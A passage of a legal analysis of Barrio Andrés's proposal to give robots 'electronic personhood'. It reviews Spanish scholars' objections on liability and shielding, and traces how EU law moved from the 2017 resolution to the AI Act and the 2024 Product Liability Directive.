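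Such a ban could also protect humans. In *De Nuevo*, where he had already discussed Darling's view, Barrio Andrés mentions that people may feel distress when they see a robot abused. The later article adds a hypothesis about human-like robots and violence, but the sentence as printed describes the robots abusing people and animals. He presumably means that people who are cruel to lifelike robots may become crueller to other people and to animals.

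Barrio Andrés writes that if humans have a duty not to harm a robot, the robot has a right not to be harmed by them. He relies on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who paired every right with a duty that someone else owes to the right's holder. But this follows only if humans owe the duty to the robot. The owner of a historic building may have a duty not to demolish it, and owes that duty to the public, not to the building. If the purpose of a ban on harming robots is to spare human feelings or prevent violence against humans, the robots need not have any rights.

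In the same article, Barrio Andrés also warns that companies could exploit people's attachment to a robotic pet or companion by pressing them to pay for upgrades or by slipping advertisements into what sounds like ordinary conversation. He is especially worried about robots for children. He does not connect this concern with Darling's argument, but if legal protection depended on how much people cared about a robot, the same companies could also obtain that protection by designing robots to win people's affection.

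He may well be right that this route is more plausible, and it fits the answers of the children in Kahn's experiment. But it leads to a different status from the one he has defended since 2018. A right not to be kicked would not help a robot compensate an injured cyclist. The two routes also suit different machines, because people feel most for robots with faces, while a faceless lorry or a share-trading program can do far more expensive damage.

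### A change of view or of timing?

Barrio Andrés has not changed his mind about the legal fiction itself. *Cuestiones actuales* cites *De Nuevo* in support of it and repeats that it could be socially useful. His doubts about self-awareness don't undermine it, since companies have legal personhood without being self-aware. His remark that personification is remote is best read as a forecast about technology and legislation. It does make the timetable less definite, because within a year he went from describing a "medium-term" solution to describing a remote possibility.

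His emphasis changed more. In *De Nuevo* he presented Darling's approach as a minority view and the electronic person as his own proposal. By the end of the year he considered her approach more plausible than his own.

The electronic person has also lost its main purpose, because Barrio Andrés now discusses ways to handle accidents involving fully automated cars that don't require the car to be a person. In *Cuestiones actuales*, he asks who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. His answer is usually the manufacturer, which built the hardware, designed or chose the software and can decide how much to spend on testing. He expects liability for traffic accidents to move from fault towards strict liability or risk management, with new forms of insurance. He also takes seriously a proposal by the American scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin to replace lawsuits over such accidents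 with an administrative compensation scheme.

So he still believes that the fiction could be useful, but his most detailed treatment of liability does not rely on it. His latest known statement on the subject, *Cuestiones actuales*, dates from late 2024. It is unknown whether the AI agents released since then have changed his forecast.

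## Objections, and the route EU law took

Barrio Andrés acknowledges that few lawyers agree with him. In *De Nuevo*, he quotes the dominant view that the law of damages is already adequate, as long as it attributes harm correctly and defines who is liable, and that a new kind of person would only complicate the system. He replies only that he disagrees and considers electronic personality a suitable instrument. This does not really answer the objection, because a suitable instrument may still be unnecessary.

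### Is existing law enough?

Méndez Serrano (2024), in *Derechos fundamentales y personalidad jurídica de los robots*, admits that the idea of robot personality scandalised her at first. After reading its defenders, she accepted that a legislator could make a robot a legal person, as legislators have done with companies, but she asks what purpose this would serve. She lists Barrio Andrés (as "Barrios Andrés") among the supporters in a footnote, though she argues against the idea in general rather than his version of it.

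She thinks its defenders start from the fallacy that a technology must fall outside the existing liability rules because it is new. Her main example is article 1902 of the Spanish Civil Code, under which anyone who harms another through fault or negligence must repair the damage. The article was written in the nineteenth century for a rural society with few machines. Drawing on the civil lawyer Joaquín Ataz López, she points out that its general wording has allowed it to survive industrialisation without amendment, while courts have adjusted the standard of care and the burden of proof.

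This shows that old rules can be adapted, but article 1902 still requires fault. A court can demand more care from the operator of a delivery robot, or make him prove that he was careful, but if he proves it, the injured cyclist still gets nothing from the operator. Méndez Serrano is therefore too optimistic when she says that the law very probably already has everything it needs. It lacks a rule that makes somebody pay for a robot's harm without fault, though Spanish law has long had such rules for other kinds of harm. Article 1905 of the same code makes the keeper of an animal pay for the harm it does, even if it escapes.

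Her better argument concerns incentives. If everyone from designer to user knew that they would answer for the harm a system does, even when it had learned the harmful behaviour by itself, they would design, advertise and use it differently. She concludes that the law should demand more from the designers of more sophisticated systems. The European Parliament reasoned in 2017 that a more autonomous robot is less of a tool in human hands, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Hers is more convincing, because a company that sells a machine whose behaviour it cannot fully predict has chosen to take a risk that the cyclist did not choose.

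Méndez Serrano also argues at length that AI cannot think or be conscious. Some of this is already out of date, including the remarks on ChatGPT's weakness at mathematics. Her legal argument doesn't depend on it, though, because even a very intelligent robot can have an owner who pays for the damage it causes.

### The open letter and the humans behind a company

In April 2018, experts in AI, robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the European Commission an open letter asking it not to follow the Parliament's suggestion. The main promoter was Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. More than two hundred people eventually signed, including the British roboticist Noel Sharkey. They supported EU rules for robots in general but objected to paragraph 59(f) of the 2017 resolution. They did not name Barrio Andrés.

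Nevejans had opposed robot personality from the start. Before the 2017 vote, she wrote a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. According to Méndez Serrano, the study concluded that no robot could take part in legal life without a human hidden behind it. Nevejans thought supporters of the idea had taken their picture of robots from novels and films.

The signatories of the letter make a similar complaint. They say that the case for the electronic person rests on a mistaken claim that liability would be impossible to prove, and that this claim overrates even the most advanced robots and misunderstands what unpredictability and self-learning involve. They then reject three possible models for the status:

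- A robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with European human rights law.
- A company needs humans behind it to represent and direct it, and a robot has none.
- A trust, in which one person manages assets for another's benefit, is complicated and would still need a human trustee as a last resort.

The first argument does not apply to Barrio Andrés's position, because he denies that robots should have the same rights as humans. The other two can be read together as a dilemma, although they seem at first to contradict each other. The signatories reject the company model because there is no human behind the robot, and the trust model because there would be one. If no human stands behind the robot, nobody can act for it, and if somebody does, the law can make that person responsible directly.

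Barrio Andrés mentions the letter in *De Nuevo* and replies that juridical persons also met with rejection at first. This does not answer the signatories, because companies had humans behind them, such as shareholders and directors, even when lawyers were still arguing about whether companies were persons, and a robot will not acquire these with time.

He could have drawn a stronger reply from his own examples. The Mar Menor lagoon has no members either, and the law appointed humans to speak for it. A legislator could likewise appoint an administrator for every robot. The letter therefore does not show that the status is impossible, and Méndez Serrano notes that its signatories never said it was. But an administered robot would closely resemble an ordinary company that owns one robot, and anyone can already set up such a company.

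Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera object to the Parliament's resolution on the basis of what a juridical person is. In their view, human association is a real phenomenon, which the law recognises, but does not invent, when it recognises a company. They argue that a machine is too different from a person for the same analogy to work.

Pérez García (2026), in *Personalidad jurídica e inteligencia artificial*, takes up the counterexample of companies that belong to other companies. He argues that every chain of ownership, however long, must end in human beings. Even if three companies own shares in one another in a circle, only the human shareholders count as real owners. Software has no such people within it. Pérez García does not name Barrio Andrés, and he concedes more to the idea than the signatories do. He accepts that positive law regularly uses fictions and that making a program a person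 would add certainty, because all claims would go through one point. But he adds that making a coconut palm a person would give the same certainty to passers-by hit by its coconuts, and would be of little use to them.

He also thinks a claim against such a person would no longer be a real lawsuit. A program pays if its designers built it to pay and its account has money in it, and the loss does not matter to it. The court would just process claims and issue compensation. This matters less than he suggests, since a cyclist with a broken arm might be quite happy with that arrangement if the account held enough to pay the claim. The problem is who would fund the account.

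### A foundation or a third kind of person

Two other Spanish authors accept some form of robot personality and deal with these difficulties differently.

Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla (2024), in *Humanize or personify?*, agrees with the majority that robots are things at present. He proposes that in the near future they could have the personality of a foundation, to solve the problem of liability for the harm AI causes. This model is more specific than Barrio Andrés's, and it starts with money instead of rights. A foundation needs no shareholders, and in Spain it is run by a board of human trustees, who would speak for the robot.

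Existing foundation law would still need changes. Spanish foundations must serve the general interest, which a robot delivering groceries for profit hardly does. The law also presumes that an endowment of €30,000 is enough, but that would cover little of the €500,000 accident in the earlier example. Legislators would have to set a higher figure and decide who contributes it. The result would be a compensation fund, which the European Parliament listed in 2017 as an option that required no new legal person.

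Pablo Ruiz Osuna goes further than Barrio Andrés and drafts a law, which Barrio Andrés has never done. Sierra Noguero (2025) reviews his book, based on a doctoral thesis defended in Tarragona in 2024, in *Pablo Ruiz Osuna, La personalidad jurídica de los autómatas inteligentes*. Ruiz Osuna compares the intelligent automaton with humans, companies and animals, and concludes that it matches none of them and belongs to a third category with legal personality. It would have rights to welfare, personality rights, the capacity to make contracts and patrimonial rights, but no family rights. Since it would have no assets of its own, it could carry liability insurance.

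Ruiz Osuna's candidates for personhood must be autonomous, able to learn and capable of feeling, and have what he calls strong AI. He says repeatedly that no such machines exist yet. Sierra Noguero calls the book pioneering but sees two difficulties in the draft law: no country has rules on robot personality that the draft could build on, and nobody knows when such machines will appear.

If a machine could really feel, that would be a reason to protect it, but one unrelated to compensation. The book therefore offers little support for the electronic person as a way to handle liability. Under Ruiz Osuna's scheme, a delivery robot without feelings would remain a thing, and the cyclist would still have to sue a human or a company.

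### Would the robot shield the people who should pay?

The most damaging objection is older than any of Barrio Andrés's texts on the subject. It came from the European Economic and Social Committee, a body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups that advises the EU institutions. In an opinion on AI adopted at its plenary session of 31 May and 1 June 2017, the committee opposed any form of legal status for robots or AI systems. Its members reasoned that liability law prevents harm as well as compensating for it, because people who expect to pay for accidents take care to avoid them. This effect could disappear if liability passed from the maker to the robot. They also feared that people would abuse the status, and they rejected the comparison with limited companies because a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company.

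That last claim is too strong, since shareholders can walk away from a bankrupt company without paying its debts. The point about prevention is sound, though, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a delivery robot has a 1% chance each year of causing a €500,000 accident, and that better brakes, which cost €2,000 a year, would halve the chance. An operator who is liable for everything saves €2,500 a year on average by fitting the brakes, so he fits them. Now suppose that only the robot is liable, that it has €300,000 of insurance and no other assets, and that the operator pays a premium which matches the risk exactly. The brakes then save him only €1,500 a year, so he does better without them. If there is an accident, the cyclist, who had no say in the decision, bears the remaining €200,000 of harm.

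Pérez García raises the same danger, describing a program with legal personality as a second screen. A company already shields its shareholders from the people it harms, and the program would shield the company. His example is AI Lawyer, a website that advertised an "artificial intelligence lawyer". Spanish law reserves the title of lawyer for members of a bar association, and practising a profession without the necessary qualification can be a crime. If the program were a legal person and a court convicted it, the people who put it online would go unpunished. He asks what purpose the program's personality would serve if the court convicted those people instead.

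He presents this as a choice between injustice and inconsistency, but the law can avoid that choice by holding both the robot and its operator responsible. An employer and an employee can owe compensation for the same accident, and both remain legal persons. So the objection is decisive only against a version of the electronic person that replaces human liability. An operator who must pay whatever the robot cannot still has a financial reason to buy safety equipment such as brakes.

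Suárez-Muñoz, who criticises the Parliament's proposal, adds in *Inteligencia Artificial* that companies already benefit when people talk about AI as if it acted on its own. His example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software did not account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings, yet prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. Companies can therefore escape blame even when AI has no legal personality, but granting it would give them another argument.

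California has ruled out an argument of this kind. Since 1 January 2026, under Assembly Bill 316, companies sued over harm done by AI that they developed, modified or used cannot defend themselves by claiming that the AI acted autonomously.

Barrio Andrés does not reply directly to the shielding objection. The principle that the law must protect humans from any harm robots cause suggests that he would not want operators to escape liability. But he also counts limited liability among the benefits of treating companies as persons, and he has not said which consideration should prevail.

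### What the EU did after 2017

In 2016 the idea seemed to be gaining support. Núñez Zorrilla (2018), in *Los nuevos retos de la Unión Europea en la regulación*, recalls that the first draft of the Parliament's resolution called it increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have legal personality. But in her article, published in spring 2018, she already described a change in the EU's position, towards treating robots as things.

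The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies confirmed the change in November 2019, concluding that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. It reasoned that the harm done by even a fully autonomous system generally comes from risks that the law can attribute to humans or existing juridical persons. Where the law cannot do so, the group thought it better to make new rules for them than to create a new kind of legal person. It also saw that an electronic person would need its own funds, which would cap liability, and that victims would then try to get round the cap by suing the people behind the robot. The group preferred strict liability for whoever operates a risky technology in public spaces.

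The Parliament then abandoned its own idea in its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI, which Méndez Serrano quotes. Members accepted that AI systems can directly or indirectly cause harm, but said that this nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system, and that legal personality was therefore unnecessary. They attached a draft law that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and required them to have insurance. If delivery robots had counted as high-risk, the cyclist could have recovered her whole €500,000 from the operator.

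Barrio Andrés does not mention the 2020 resolution in *De Nuevo*, although he wrote the article more than three years later. He still cites the Parliament as a pioneer of the electronic person, without saying that it had changed its mind.

The Commission did not adopt the Parliament's draft. It worked on three other laws:

| Law | What it does or would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Sets safety and other duties for AI systems according to risk | Adopted in June 2024 |
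| AI Liability Directive | Would have made fault easier to litigate in AI cases | Proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Makes producers pay for defective products, including software | Adopted in October 2024; national laws due by 9 December 2026 |

The AI Act does not determine who compensates a victim, and Barrio Andrés describes its purpose as preventive rather than corrective. But its duties fall on humans and organisations. It defines a deployer, the party that uses an AI system under its own authority, as a natural or legal person or a public body. Sierra Noguero takes this definition as evidence that EU legislators have forgotten about rights for robots.

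The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. In 2024, Méndez Serrano cited it as a sign that the law was adapting without robot personality, and thought it might start to apply that year. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National rules such as article 1902 therefore still govern claims based on fault.

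The new Product Liability Directive, which replaces the one from 1985, comes close to the wider system of liability for defective products that Barrio Andrés had called for "as a minimum". He had argued for this system in his book on the internet of things, and *De Nuevo* includes it as a more modest proposal alongside the electronic person.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud programs, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control, even if the robot was sound when it left the factory. It can therefore be liable to a cyclist whom a robot hits the day after a faulty update. If several firms are liable for the same damage, she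 can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves.

It also makes the defect easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Black boxes would still be useful under these rules because they would record evidence that a court could order the manufacturer to disclose.

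Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws. The new rules will cover products that reach the market after that date, so robots already on the market by then will stay under the old rules. Spain has to revise the product liability provisions in its 2007 consumer protection statute.

The cyclist must still show that the product was defective, although a court may sometimes presume this. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. The defence may cover some unpredictable behaviour. If the operator was also careful, the cyclist may recover nothing. Such cases led the Parliament to consider an electronic person in 2017. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would only have made fault easier to prove, so it would not have helped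 her. Strict liability for operators, which the experts recommended in 2019 and the Parliament in 2020, would have covered her, but the EU has not adopted it.
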